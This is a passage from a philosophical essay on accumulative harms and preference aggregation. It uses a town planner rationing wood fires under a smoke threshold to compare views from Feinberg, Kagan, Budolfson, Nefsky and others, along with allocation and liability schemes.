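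Part of the answer is that an aggregator should test only the sets of preferences it might actually satisfy. Thacher reports that Feinberg made a similar exception for conduct. In Feinberg's view, the law should leave people alone if so few of them are likely to do something that the total will stay below the threshold, even though it would be harmful if everybody did it. Similarly, if only 50 residents want fires, the aggregator doesn't need to consider what would happen if 100 residents had them.

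Feinberg did not extend this exception to cases where everyone has an interest in doing the thing and the total stays low only because enough people hold back out of moral scruple or public spirit. This matters when an aggregator's only information is what people ask for. Suppose all 100 residents want fires, but 40 don't apply because they are worried about the smoke. The planner receives 60 requests and grants them all. The air stays clear, but the most considerate residents go without, and the planner has no record that they wanted fires.

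A narrower definition of harm would also reduce the number of harmful sets. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025) use the term "scope problem" for the general difficulty that if harm covers too much, a principle that permits coercion to prevent harm stops being liberal. They propose, roughly, that a living thing suffers harm when bodily damage or its surroundings impair its capacity to meet its needs. For people as citizens, harm also includes damage to their capacity to judge what is just and what makes a life good. Being shocked or offended is not enough. On this account, a delay on the way to the beach would probably not count as harm, but damaged lungs would, so the definition removes many trivial cases without changing the town's problem.

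The worry is also less serious if belonging to a harmful set is only a reason to compare the possible arrangements. Thacher, following Feinberg, describes two ways to deal with an accumulative harm. If the conduct has little value, as littering does, the law can ban it. If people value it, as they value driving, the law can limit the total to a safe level. Wood fires are like driving, because people value them. If nearly every preference belongs to some harmful set, rejecting every preference that does would leave people with almost nothing, but limiting the total would not.

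### Why the victims' rights may not be enough

A liberal may accept that the smoke is bad and still insist that the planner can act against a resident only if that resident violates someone's rights. Kernohan argues in *Rights against Polluters* that the language of rights is adequate when pollution has a single source, such as one factory, but fails when the harm is both accumulative and public. He considers Hart's will-based theory of rights and the interest-based theories of David Lyons and Joseph Raz, and concludes that none of them can justify protecting people from such harms.

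The fires illustrate the problem. On a will theory, a right-holder controls another person's duty and can waive it. But a resident who does not mind smoke cannot waive a duty to keep the air clean on behalf of the other 99 people who breathe it. On an interest theory, someone has a right if her interest is important enough to place another person under a duty. A resident's interest in healthy lungs is surely important, but it is hard to see how it could give one particular neighbour a duty to put out his fire when 100 are burning, because the air would be just as bad if he did.

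If only rights counted, then, 100 people could make one another ill and none of them would have a complaint against the others. Kernohan concludes that pollution regulation should aim to prevent harm to people's interests rather than to protect their rights. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the planner should do nothing, but it does not show that she should give less weight to anybody's wish for a fire, because she can protect everyone's interest in clean air by allowing only 60 fires.

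Rights may also become useful again when one person decides how many fires to allow. The residents have no good complaint against any one neighbour, but they may have one against a planner who permits 100 fires when she could have permitted 60, because her decision is enough to cause the harm, as a single polluter's would be.

### Discounting compared with punishment

Von Hirsch and Baker were arguing about criminal law, and discounting a preference is much less serious than sending someone to prison. Edwards's *Harm Principles* lists many of the harms of making something a crime. Prisoners may suffer abuse or trauma, and their families suffer too. An accusation can damage someone's prospects even if no conviction follows, and a person can lose a job over a criminal record even if the court imposes no punishment. People who never break the law may also avoid lawful activities for fear of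 prosecution.

Simester and von Hirsch insist on wrongdoing largely because a conviction expresses blame, and they hold that people have a moral right not to be falsely censured as criminals. A planner who discounts a resident's preference because there are already 60 fires does not censure her, so the argument from fair imputation is much weaker when applied to planning.

But the comparison with punishment is less reassuring in other respects. If the planner controls whether a resident may have a fire, a discount can have the same practical effect as a ban. It can also be harder to challenge, because someone whose preference an aggregator has quietly discounted may never find out, whereas a defendant knows the charge and can answer it in court. And an aggregator that makes thousands of decisions can discount the same person's preferences again and again. The original complaint was about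 being treated differently because of other people's wishes, and it applies even to a mild discount, just as a small fine is still unfair if the person did not do what they are fined for.

Discounting can also fail to prevent the harm. Suppose the planner responds to the smoke by halving the weight of every preference about fires, so that each fire counts for 2.5 units of benefit instead of 5. If she still judges each fire only by what it would do alone, she will approve all 100, because each still has some benefit and does no harm by itself, and the smoke will remain.

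Now suppose the planner has limited the town to 60 fires but keeps the discount. One vacant plot remains. A resident with a permitted fire wants to store logs there, which is worth 5 units to her, and the flute player wants a practice hut, which is worth 4. The planner counts the log store as 2.5 and gives the plot to the flute player. The discount leaves the town 1 unit worse off and prevents no harm from smoke, because the 60 fires were already harmless. The liberal view is right about this case, because once the planner has limited the number of fires, she has no further reason to discount their owners' preferences.

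### What happens when non-interference becomes a general rule

Some liberals might want a stronger guarantee, built into the method of aggregation, that society will not turn against a person because of something that affects only her. In *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (2020), the economists Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani proved that any rule that gives this guarantee in a fully general form and also respects unanimity must be a dictatorship.

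The rules in question rank outcomes by how well off each person is in them. Suppose that society ranks outcome u above outcome v. Something then happens to one person that changes her welfare and nobody else's, so that u becomes u′ and v becomes v′. The principle of non-interference applies if two conditions hold:

- Her welfare has moved in the same direction in both outcomes, though not necessarily by the same amount.
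- She is better off in u′ than in v′.

In that case, society must not now rank v′ above u′. The idea is that her good or bad luck is nobody else's business, and she still does better under the option that society was going to choose, so switching to the other option would penalise her for that luck. Unanimity requires only that if everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, society ranks it higher.

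The two requirements conflict, though both sound modest. Suppose a society has two people, Ada and Ben, and each outcome is written as (Ada's welfare, Ben's welfare). Society makes two judgements that would both follow from adding up welfare.

| Society prefers | Whose welfare then falls | The outcomes become | Non-interference forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) to (2, 6) | Ada's | (2, 1) and (1, 6) | ranking (1, 6) above (2, 1) |
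| (0, 100) to (3, 3) | Ben's | (0, 5) and (3, 2) | ranking (3, 2) above (0, 5) |

In the first row, society sides with Ada because she gains 8 units and Ben loses only 5. In the second, it sides with Ben because he gains 97 and she loses only 3. But the principle then leads to a contradiction:

1. Both people are better off with (3, 2) than with (2, 1), so society must rank (3, 2) higher.
2. The first row forbids society to rank (1, 6) above (2, 1), so (2, 1) must be at least as high.
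3. Both people are better off with (1, 6) than with (0, 5), so society must rank (1, 6) higher.

So society must rank (3, 2) above (0, 5), which contradicts the second row. Society therefore has to give up one of its two original judgements, although both seemed sensible.

The argument works with other numbers too, because each use of the principle can shrink a person's gain without letting society overrule her. In the first row, Ada's gain falls from 8 units to 1 while Ben's loss stays at 5, and society still may not overrule her. After enough such steps, if Ada wins one disagreement with Ben, she has to win all of them, however little she gains and however much he loses. Mariotti and Veneziani's theorem shows that, for any finite number of people, society must prefer whatever is better for one particular person.

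Weaker versions of the principle avoid this result. One applies only when the person's welfare changes by the same amount in both outcomes. Adding up welfare satisfies this version, because the difference between the two totals stays the same. If Ada had lost 1 unit in each outcome, her advantage would still have been 8, and the sum would still have favoured her. Another version applies only when the person's welfare changes by the same proportion in both outcomes. Multiplying people's welfare together satisfies this version if all the numbers are positive.

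A third version of the principle covers only losses. It is compatible with a rule that ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person, then the next worst-off, and so on. That rule avoids the difficulty above because it ranks (2, 6) above (10, 1) from the start. However, it violates the full principle when somebody gains. For example, it ranks (3, 4) above (1, 10). If Ada's welfare then rises to 20 in the first outcome and 9 in the second, the rule ranks the second higher, because the worst-off person has 9 there and only 4 in the first.

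The planner can therefore give every resident's wish for a fire its full weight without creating a dictator, by adding up welfare. But she cannot promise that no resident will ever lose out after a change that affects only that resident. Suppose two residents want the last of the 60 fires, and the planner chooses the one who would enjoy it more. If that resident then buys an electric heater and has less to gain from a fire, the planner may give the fire to the other, even though the heater has not affected anybody else.

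## Whether one more preference makes an expected difference

Following Kagan's argument, we could repair a test of single preferences by counting the small chance that one more fire brings down the smoke. But the planner's figure of 10 units per fire assumes that every number of other fires, from 0 to 99, is equally likely. Most planners know more than that. If the expected harm of each fire is close to zero given what they know, the repaired test permits all 100 fires, just as the marginal test did.

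### Buffers

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) imagines a man called Richard who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. They cost so little to make that he prints 20,000 at the start of each month, far more than he needs, and sells the leftovers to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month.

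On Kagan's reasoning, a buyer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts, an expected increase of one shirt. Budolfson thinks this is plainly wrong, because anyone who knows Richard's sales record knows that the total will almost certainly not land on 18,001. Suppose that monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with about 95 percent of months between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance that Richard sells exactly 18,000 other shirts is then about 1 in 80 billion, so one purchase adds less than a ten-millionth of a shirt to expected production.

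Budolfson calls this kind of slack a buffer. Meat supply chains have it too, since wholesalers can sell old stock to dog food plants, and some ranchers respond to a bad market by feeding their cattle less. He thinks a buffer's reliability matters more than its size. If Richard's sales typically swung by 3,000 shirts a month instead of 500, the gap below the threshold would be just as wide, but one purchase would add about 0.4 of a shirt.

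The town has a buffer as well. Suppose the planner knows from past records that about 95 fires burn every night. If each of the other 99 residents independently lights a fire with a probability of 95 percent, the chance that exactly 60 of them light one is about 5 × 10^-25. The expected harm of one fire is then about 5 × 10^-22 units, compared with 5 units of enjoyment. Every fire therefore passes when judged by its own expected effect, even though the smoke comes down every night.

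That calculation makes the planner too confident, because a mild winter or a rise in the price of wood would affect everybody at once. But she can allow the fire without trusting her records completely. Suppose she thinks there is a probability q that they are useless, in which case every number of other fires is equally likely again. The chance that one fire crosses the threshold is then about q/100. She should refuse the fire only if that chance is above 1 in 200, which means q must be above 1/2.

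### Whether anyone knows where the total stands

Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds further apart rather than removing them. A purchase is then less likely to cross a threshold but has a larger effect if it does, and Kagan had already allowed for rare, large effects. Budolfson doubts that the effect grows enough to compensate. He argues that even if one purchase moved the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change the size of their herds, because they tend to raise as many animals as they can afford. Hedden answers that this covers only the short run. Lower profits this year leave ranchers with less to spend next year, and may lead a few to switch to sheep.

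His other reply is that Budolfson tells his readers what Richard sells and where the threshold is, while a shopper knows neither of these things about chickens. Hedden thinks that even industry experts could not say roughly where the thresholds lie. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell adds that the argument from buffers works only if consumption is stable or easy to predict. Someone thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons has some reason to suspect that other people are too.

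Chappell concedes that people can reasonably disagree about how predictable others are. Hedden goes further and accepts that no argument from first principles can show that one purchase does expected harm, because the answer depends on the buyer's evidence. He says that as people learn more about the thresholds and about one another, the expected effect of a single act will probably shrink, except for the rare person who turns out to be at a threshold. He thinks polls often give voters this kind of knowledge.

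This concession matters more for an aggregator than for a shopper. An aggregator may have a complete record of what people ask for and what they get, which would put it in the position of Richard's customer rather than the chicken buyer. When 95 fires are burning, better records make the planner surer that one more fire changes nothing, and a test that judges fires one at a time then detects less of the smoke.

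Chappell has another answer to Budolfson in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), which depends on whether enough people are willing to change their behaviour to get through the buffer. With 95 fires burning, 35 residents would have to go without one. If only 20 are willing, they cannot clear the air together, so it is no failure of consequentialism if it implies that none of them should bother. If 50 are willing, Chappell thinks nobody has good grounds for being so confident that the buffer will hold.

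The second half of this argument seems too quick. Fifty residents may all be willing to go without a fire if it would help, but each may correctly predict from the last ten winters that the others will light theirs tonight. Their confidence is justified, and because they all share it, they all light their fires and the smoke comes down.

Even without a buffer, one contribution may change nothing if the total keeps rising, because somebody else is bound to cross the threshold soon. Vance quotes a manuscript in which Budolfson says that if one person's greenhouse gas emissions had not passed a tipping point, someone else's would have done so at essentially the same time. Suppose a lake dies once a million litres of waste have run into it, and 10,000 litres run in every day. Keeping back one litre postpones the lake's death by less than nine seconds.

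Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, allows an exception. Emissions may one day peak and then fall, and if the peak coincided exactly with a tipping point, one car journey could determine whether the world ever crossed it. She considers this highly unlikely. She also rejects the philosopher John Broome's reply that even a tiny delay matters because the weather is chaotic, arguing that a delay of a fraction of a second is as likely to make a storm milder as worse.

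### Harms with no sharp edge

So far both sides have assumed that there is a threshold somewhere, but Nefsky questioned this in a 2011 reply to Kagan. In what she calls nontriggering cases, the boundary between one morally relevant outcome and the next is vague, so no single act can change one into the other. Kagan had supposed that when a village overfishes a lake, some particular fish is one too many. Nefsky thinks there might be no such fish, because there might be no sharp line between a population that can replenish itself and one that cannot.

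The difficulty goes back to an ancient puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) illustrates with a heap of wheat. One grain is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Repeating that step seems to prove that no number of grains is a heap.

In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, Chappell replies that only the words are vague. Each fish has a definite number of offspring, even if people may disagree about when to stop calling the population healthy. Either each fish taken makes the population's prospects slightly worse, or a few of them make a larger difference. In *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), he notes that even ice has an exact minimum size, because it takes at least 275 water molecules to form the crystal.

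In a comment on Chappell's 2013 post, a reader raised one of Nefsky's examples, in which two poor communities have an equal claim to a large supply of water. Giving one of them an extra drop does not seem to make the division less fair. Chappell granted that this kind of case was more compelling, although he doubts that fairness matters in itself. His answer therefore works better for an aggregator that accounts only for smoke than for one that also accounts for rough equality.

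Nefsky also describes a machine that registers electrical charge only in whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage in tiny steps, and somewhere near one kilovolt a small mechanical fluctuation makes the reading jump. It seems wrong to say that the last step caused the jump. Chappell agrees about the last step, but he argues that, given the fluctuation that actually occurred, there was some lowest voltage at which the reading would have jumped, and some step, perhaps an earlier one, reached it.

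Fluctuations change the planner's figures, though. Suppose the wind varies, so that the number of fires the air can absorb on a given night is equally likely to be any number from 51 to 70. The 61st fire then has a 1 in 20 chance of bringing down the smoke, so its expected harm is 50 units instead of 1,000. Every fire from the 52nd to the 71st has the same expected harm, while the 95th still has none.

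Gunnemyr argues that the leading theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of collective harm, but that it may be one nobody can perceive. This is awkward for Kagan, who counts only differences in pain that someone can feel, but not for Hedden, who accepts that pain can differ without anyone noticing. Hedden uses an argument much like Parfit's about the dial to conclude that at least one step on the torture machine must change how painful it is.

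But Hedden also concedes that a change in how good an outcome is need not be a change for the worse. A career in philosophy may be neither better nor worse than one in journalism, even after a raise of $100. Philosophers call such options "on a par". Hedden imagines a torture machine that alternates between burning and throbbing pain as it gets stronger, so that no setting is worse than the one before, although the last is far worse than the first. He relies on a disputed theory of rational choice to condemn turning the machine up by one setting, and even that theory permits it if the torturer knows how many others will act.

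In another example from Nefsky, which Chappell quotes, every torturer gets a back massage for taking part. Each adds only a fifth of a barely noticeable difference to a single victim's pain, which the massage seems to outweigh. Chappell answers that if it does, then a thousand massages outweigh the victim's agony, and a utilitarian who approves of each step must approve of the whole. Anyone who finds that monstrous is objecting to the way utilitarians add up small benefits, and would object just as much if a single torturer did all the harm.

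Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, thinks that some steps really do make no difference to how anyone feels. He sets out four claims that look plausible but cannot all be true:

- Whether an act is wrong depends only on what that act changes, with everyone else's acts held fixed.
- An act is wrong only if someone can expect to experience harm as a result.
- In some cases, everyone's contributions together cause pain, but no single contribution changes how the victim feels.
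- It is always wrong to contribute to something that causes harm.

Kagan in effect rejects the third claim because the victim's reports of pain change. Spiekermann replies that a victim can say "this feels the same as the last setting" and "now it hurts" without making a mistake. He thinks pain works like color, where each shade in a long series can look identical to the next even though the series runs from green to orange.

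Spiekermann gives up the first claim instead. Suppose that the victim never notices one more press of the button but always notices two. If one torturer presses and another might or might not, Spiekermann counts the first press as adding to the expected harm, because the two presses together may cause pain that neither would cause alone. He in effect rejects a premise of Elga's argument, that an act is permissible if it leaves the victim no worse off however things turn out.

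Spiekermann then has to weaken the fourth claim too. If 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons, nobody else in any pair has a choice left to make, so he thinks the last torturer may press his. Parfit was inclined to disagree. Spiekermann's account, which he presents only as a sketch, therefore has the same difficulty with the 95 fires as Kagan's. The other residents could in principle act differently, but the planner is almost certain they won't, so each fire adds almost nothing to the expected harm.

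### When everyone follows the same advice

The expected-harm test can also classify too many acts as wrong. Nefsky illustrates this with two drivers. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool and takes her SUV out on Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods to go hiking. If Green's trip is longer, the two drives can produce the same emissions, and so the same expected harm. The women may also enjoy their drives equally. In that case, if Lavish's drive is wrong by this test, Green's is too.

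When the planner applied the test to each request separately, every fire in the town failed it. If the residents apply it themselves, nobody lights a fire and the town loses 300 units of harmless enjoyment.

The mistake comes from the odds, because if all 100 residents reason in the same way, they will all reach the same decision, and the number of other fires will be either 0 or 99, never 60. A resident who realises that no one else will light a fire should therefore put the expected harm of her own at zero and light it. If everyone realises this, all 100 fires burn, and each resident can again say correctly that hers makes no difference.

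A rule for everyone has to be chosen with its own effect on the total in mind. Suppose the residents cannot communicate, but each follows the advice to light a fire with a probability of 49 percent. About 49 fires burn on an average night, the smoke comes down on about 1 night in 100, and the expected total is about 234 units. That is less than the 300 units from exactly 60 fires, because the number of fires varies by chance, but it is far better than zero or −500.

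The question "what if everybody did that?" goes wrong in a similar way. Hedden points out that people would starve if everybody decided not to produce food, yet most people may permissibly leave farming to others, because they know that enough food will be produced without them. He defends judging acts one at a time, and he accepts that this can lead to bad collective results. In one example, infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many of them flip it. No single flip can turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so consequentialism permits each person to flip, and they may all end up in hell. Hedden therefore denies that morality must guarantee that a group does best when each of its members does what is right.

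### A planner who sets the total

Someone judging individuals can make that denial, but it does not help a planner, who has to choose a good outcome for the group. Unlike the residents, she can also decide on many fires at once. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, retell an example from one of Nefsky's papers that shows the difference. Three people want to feed some starving hikers from a vending machine that sells granola bars at $4 each and gives no change. One person has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill, and the third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars with $3 left over, so the quarter doesn't buy another bar.

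Now suppose four people have a quarter each. Together, their quarters would bring the total to $16, which buys another bar, and somebody holding all four coins would see this at once. But any one of the four who expects the other three to keep their coins can say that hers would be wasted.

The planner can likewise refuse 35 of the 95 fires and clear the air, even if she is certain that refusing only one would achieve nothing. Budolfson's objection does not apply to that decision. She also avoids the residents' opposite mistake, because she can see how many fires she has already refused and stop at 35.

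These advantages depend on how much she controls. If she decides on only 20 of the 95 fires, refusing all 20 leaves 75 burning, so her residents lose 100 units of enjoyment and the smoke still comes down. In Chappell's terms, B is 35 and C is 20. If the town instead has five planners with 20 residents each, and all 100 residents want fires, clearing the air means refusing 40, which no planner can do alone. Each can truthfully say that refusing only her own 20 would not clear the air, so the planners have the same problem with one another that the residents had.

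Nefsky's objection also matters less to a planner with full control, because she does not need to find the fire that makes the air worse. She can compare 40 fires with 60 or 80, and differences of that size are easy to notice even if the effect of one more fire is not. If she suspects that the air starts to get worse somewhere between 50 fires and 70, she can stop at 50. If the real limit is 60, the town will have lost 50 units through her caution, compared with the 1,000 she was trying to avoid losing. She still needs some idea of how harm depends on the total.

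### Measuring how harm responds

Budolfson and Hedden disagree about how much people know, but they agree that the answer in a particular case depends on how the mechanism works. In the town's case, the planner would need to measure how a small change in the number of fires affects the smoke. She could allow 95 fires on some evenings and 90 on others. She should choose the evenings by lot, because people may want more fires on cold, still nights, when smoke also clears more slowly.

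Small changes are hard to measure. Suppose the weather alone gives the nightly harm a standard deviation of about 100 units, and each fire adds 10. To detect the effect of one fire at twice its standard error, the planner would need about 800 evenings with the fire and 800 without it. To detect the effect of five fires, she would need about 32 of each. It therefore makes sense to vary the total by several fires at a time and calculate the average effect per fire.

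| Change in harm when fires fall from 95 to 90 | Average effect of one fire in that range | What it means for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | A test of single fires will pass them all, so she has to try larger cuts |
| Falls by 50 units | 10 units | Each fire does more harm than good at this level, so she can judge them singly |
| Falls by 1,000 units | 200 units | There is a threshold in this range, so she should keep the total at 90 or look for the exact limit |

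The first result supports Budolfson's claim that one fire more or less makes no difference near 95, but an aggregator that treated the fires as harmless because of it would leave the town in smoke. In the invented town, harm stays the same through the first 34 cuts and disappears with the 35th. A planner who has only seen between 90 and 100 fires cannot learn this from her records, however many evenings they cover. She has to try a winter with far fewer fires, find a similar town that has tried it, or rely on a model of how smoke builds up.

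## Who should give way when not every preference can be satisfied

If 100 residents want a fire and the town's air can take only 60 fires, 40 residents have to go without, and the smoke gives no basis for choosing which 40. Feinberg (1984), in *Harm to Others*, defended the prevention of harm as a legitimate purpose of coercive legislation. For pollution, he proposed that a public authority set a safe total and share out permissions that add up to it. Anyone who then exceeds her share does wrong, even if her extra smoke would have harmed nobody by itself.

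A resident who lights the 61st fire without a permit breaks a limit she knew about. The planner can hold her responsible for that without blaming her for her neighbours' fires. This partly meets the demand for fair imputation.

People value fires, which is a reason to limit them rather than ban them, but this doesn't help the planner choose between residents who all want one. Caney's *Just Emissions* raises the same problem for the climate, where a limit on greenhouse gases doesn't determine how to distribute the right to emit them.

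### Four ways to cut 100 fires to 60

So far, every fire has been worth 5 units to its owner. Suppose instead that a fire is worth 8 units to each of 50 keen residents and 2 units to each of the other 50, so the average is still 5. Sixty fires do no harm, so the planner only has to compare how much enjoyment they bring.

She could draw lots every night. On average 30 of the winners would be keen, and the total would be 30 × 8 + 30 × 2 = 300 units. She could also ration fires equally by dividing the town into five groups of 20 and letting three groups light fires each night. Every resident would then have a fire three nights in five, and the total would again be 300. Over a long winter the two methods hardly differ, since a resident who enters 100 nightly lotteries will rarely win fewer than 50 of them. A single draw for the whole winter has the same average total but is much harsher, because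 it leaves 40 people with no fire at all, including about 20 keen residents who miss out on 8 units every night.

If the planner gives priority to those who want a fire most, all 50 keen residents and ten of the others get one. The total rises to 50 × 8 + 10 × 2 = 420 units.

A price of 2 units per fire can do the same. The keen residents all buy, and ten of the others, who don't mind either way, can take the remaining places. (At any price between 2 and 8, only the 50 keen residents buy and the total is 400.) The planner collects 60 × 2 = 120 units a night and can return 1.2 units to each resident.

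| Rule | Total per night | Average for a keen resident | Average for each of the others | Who goes without | Does exaggerating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly lottery | 300 | 4.8 | 1.2 | A different 40 each night | No |
| Equal rationing | 300 | 4.8 | 1.2 | Everyone, two nights in five | No |
| Priority by intensity | 420 | 8 | 0.4 | 40 of the less keen, every night | Yes |
| Price of 2, proceeds shared | 420 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 40 of the less keen, who get money instead | No |

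Priority by intensity depends on what people tell the planner. A less keen resident loses nothing by claiming that a fire is worth 8 units to her. If 25 of them do so, 75 people appear to be keen and the planner must draw lots among them. About 40 truly keen residents and 20 of the exaggerators win, and the total falls to 360 units. The 25 less keen residents who told the truth get nothing. If all 50 exaggerate, the result is an ordinary lottery, and the total falls to 300 units.

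The lottery and the ration give residents no reason to exaggerate how much they want a fire, because the planner never asks. People may still enter the lottery for fires they hardly want, since entry is free. A price discourages exaggeration because a resident who overstates her wish has to pay for it.

If everyone can pay, the price looks like the best rule on these figures, because the less keen residents do as well as they would under rationing and the keen ones do better. But suppose ten of the keen residents are too poor to spend 2 units on a fire. Ten less keen residents then buy those places, the total drops to 40 × 8 + 20 × 2 = 360, and ten people who badly want a fire go without.

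The planner can reduce this problem by giving every resident permits for three nights in five and letting residents sell them to each other. The ten poor residents can then use their own permits without paying. If the other 40 keen residents buy enough permits to have a fire every night, an average of 46 keen residents and 14 others light one each night, for a total of 396.

She might also think it unfair that priority by intensity leaves the same 40 people with nothing every night. A harm floor of 1 unit would give each less keen resident a fire every second night, but would lower the total from 420 to 330.

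### Charging everyone for the excess

An agency may be able to measure the pollution in a river without being able to prove how much came from each factory. It then cannot use fines for individual emissions, pollution taxes or tradable permits, which all depend on measuring each polluter's emissions. Cooter and Porat's *Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (2005) proposes that the agency make each contributor liable for *all* the harm above the permitted total.

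In one example, two factories each put 150 units of pollution into a river and three others each put in 100, for a total of 600. An agency sets a target of 500. If the factories carry on as before, each of the five owes damages for the full excess of 100 units, so together they pay for 500 units.

Making each factory liable for the whole excess gives it the right incentive to cut back, even if the charge seems too high at first. Suppose a factory can reduce the harm it does by 50 units at a cost of 25, which is worth doing. If each of the five factories had to pay a fifth of the total harm, cutting back would save it only 10 units, and it would go on polluting. If it is liable for the whole excess, cutting back saves it the full 50, as long as the total is at least that far above the target. The agency only has to measure the total pollution in the river. Once the total falls to the target,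 nobody pays anything.

The agency may not know the best target in advance. Cooter and Porat suggest starting with a generous target and lowering it each year until the factories would rather pay than cut further. Further cuts would then cost more than the harm they prevent, so the agency should raise the target slightly and keep it there.

They also describe a real arrangement of this kind for farms whose phosphorus runs into the Florida Everglades. The state planned to raise the property tax on all the farmers, starting at $24.89 an acre in 1996 and rising to at most $35. The farmers could avoid the increase if phosphorus from the whole basin fell by more than 25 percent, whichever farms made the cuts.

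The scheme would fail in the town if the planner based it on harm. With 100 fires burning, the harm is 1,000 units above the permitted total of zero, so each resident owes 1,000 units. A resident who puts out her fire still owes 1,000. Cooter and Porat acknowledge that people who respond only to small changes can get stuck on a low peak. The town with 100 fires is on such a peak in Parfit's landscape of outcomes.

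The planner can avoid the problem by charging for smoke instead of harm. Suppose a gauge above the town shows how many fires are burning but not whose they are, and every household owes 5 units for each fire above 60, whether or not it has lit one. With 100 fires burning, a less keen resident who puts hers out loses 2 units of enjoyment and saves 5. A keen resident would lose 8 to save 5, so she keeps hers. The less keen residents have a reason to keep putting out fires until 60 are left, and the total is then 420 units. This is the same result as priority by intensity, but the planner doesn't have to ask residents how much they want a fire or check individual chimneys.

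But this requires every household to watch the gauge and react sensibly. If one careless resident lights a 61st fire, all 100 households owe 5 units each, a total of 500 units for a fire worth at most 8. Cooter and Porat recommend their rule only where there are few contributors, and 100 households may already be too many. They expect the objection that the rule is "collective punishment", and reply that once everyone has adjusted, nobody pays for harm that someone else caused.

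That reply works only if nobody, including the agency, makes mistakes. If the right target is 500 but the agency sets it at 400 by mistake, five factories that each do 100 units of harm will owe 500 units between them for behaving as they should. They can avoid paying by agreeing to cut pollution further than is worthwhile. A factory close to bankruptcy causes a different problem. It has little reason to cut back because it could never pay the damages, and the other factories become liable for its pollution.

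### Moving the smoke around

The rules so far determine who must put out their fire. Sometimes the planner can reduce the harm without putting out any fires, by changing who breathes the smoke or when. Rowell (2012), in *Allocating Pollution*, makes this argument about pollutants whose harm is not proportional to the dose.

She imagines three people, Tom, Dick and Larry, and three units of a pollutant that somebody has to breathe. The authority can spread the pollutant, so that each person breathes one unit, or bunch it, so that Larry breathes all three. The total exposure is the same either way, but the total harm depends on the substance.

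| How harm rises with the dose | Harm if spread | Harm if bunched on Larry |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 3 | 3 |
| One unit is harmless, and harm rises after that | 0 | 2 |
| Each extra unit does more harm than the last | 3 | 7 |
| Each extra unit does less harm than the last | 12 | 7 |

In the second row, as with the wood fires, a small enough dose does nothing, so the planner can spread the smoke over time. Suppose the air clears overnight, and the 40 less keen residents who have no evening fire would each get 1 unit from a morning fire. If they light fires then, all 100 residents have a fire, the smoke never comes down, and the total is 420 + 40 × 1 = 460 units.

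The last row is more troubling. Rowell thinks silica and asbestos may behave this way, in which case the authority would do the least total harm by exposing Larry to everything. She treats whether this is fair as a separate question from how much harm it does. The question is pressing because authorities have not chosen at random whom to expose. She cites a government study of eight southeastern American states that found three-quarters of the hazardous waste landfills it examined were in poor communities of colour.

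Trading can also move pollution in ways a planner didn't intend. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, whom Rowell quotes, points out that emissions trading concentrates pollution where people buy permits and reduces it where they sell them. If most of the town's keen residents live on one street, a market in permits could leave that street full of smoke even though the town has only 60 fires.

### What people owe before anyone sets a limit

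Feinberg's answer assumes that an authority exists and does its job. Kahn asks what individuals should do when no authority does, as with climate change, where no government has jurisdiction over all the polluters. She argues that individuals have two duties. When serious harm is close, they should refrain from the kind of act that contributes to it, provided that enough restraint could still prevent the harm. In the longer term, they should work with others to create institutions that prevent such harm.

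Kahn draws on Parfit's smallest group for the idea that a duty of restraint should fall on as few people as possible. She tests it with a case in which three chemicals react in a lake to produce a gas that kills six people. Twenty people release the first chemical, thirty the second and forty the third, and the gas forms whenever all three are present, in any amount. The smallest group that could prevent the deaths is the first twenty. But it seems unfair that they alone should have to stop, because they have done nothing that the other seventy have not done. The rule is also unreliable, because the gas still forms if even one of the twenty ignores it.

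The second problem would be severe in the town. Suppose the duty falls on exactly 40 residents, and each independently obeys it nine nights in ten. The chance that all 40 obey on the same night is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent, so the smoke comes down almost every night.

Kahn therefore prefers a duty that falls on everyone whose acts would contribute. If all 100 residents try not to light a fire and nine in ten succeed, only about ten fires burn. The air is safe, but most of the harmless enjoyment is lost. Kahn would make the duty less demanding by exempting people with strong reasons, as when a city bans petrol and diesel cars from its centre but exempts drivers with physical disabilities.

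Exempting the 50 keen residents would work well in the town. Their fires leave room for ten more, and if each of the other residents lights a fire anyway one night in ten, the smoke comes down on only about 1 night in 100. The expected total is then about 400 units, close to the 420 that a planner could achieve. But people who exempt themselves are as tempted to exaggerate as people who report their preferences to a planner.

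People who restrain themselves also have to make sacrifices without knowing whether enough others will join them. *Responsibility in the Commons* (Vogel 2015) gives the example of catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust. Every driver might gladly pay $300 for clean air, but none has a reason to fit a converter alone, because one clean car has almost no effect on the smog. A guarantee that everyone else will fit one solves the problem.

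Governments can provide such guarantees, which is one reason Kahn prefers government action to private restraint in the long run. They can also divide the burden in more complicated ways than a moral rule could, and decide who has to do what when several arrangements would work. Meylan-Stevenson similarly holds that the state should be primarily responsible for air quality.

The duty to build institutions requires different things in different circumstances. A person might support a party, sign a petition or help to start a new organisation, and she should adjust her efforts to what others are doing. Kahn leaves open whether the duty falls mainly on those who contribute to the harm, those who benefit from it, those best able to act, or everyone. She also concedes that coercive authorities have committed terrible crimes, so people who set one up need to limit its power. Once a fair and effective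 institution is running, the duty of restraint lapses, and people need only stay within the limits it sets and make sure it keeps working.

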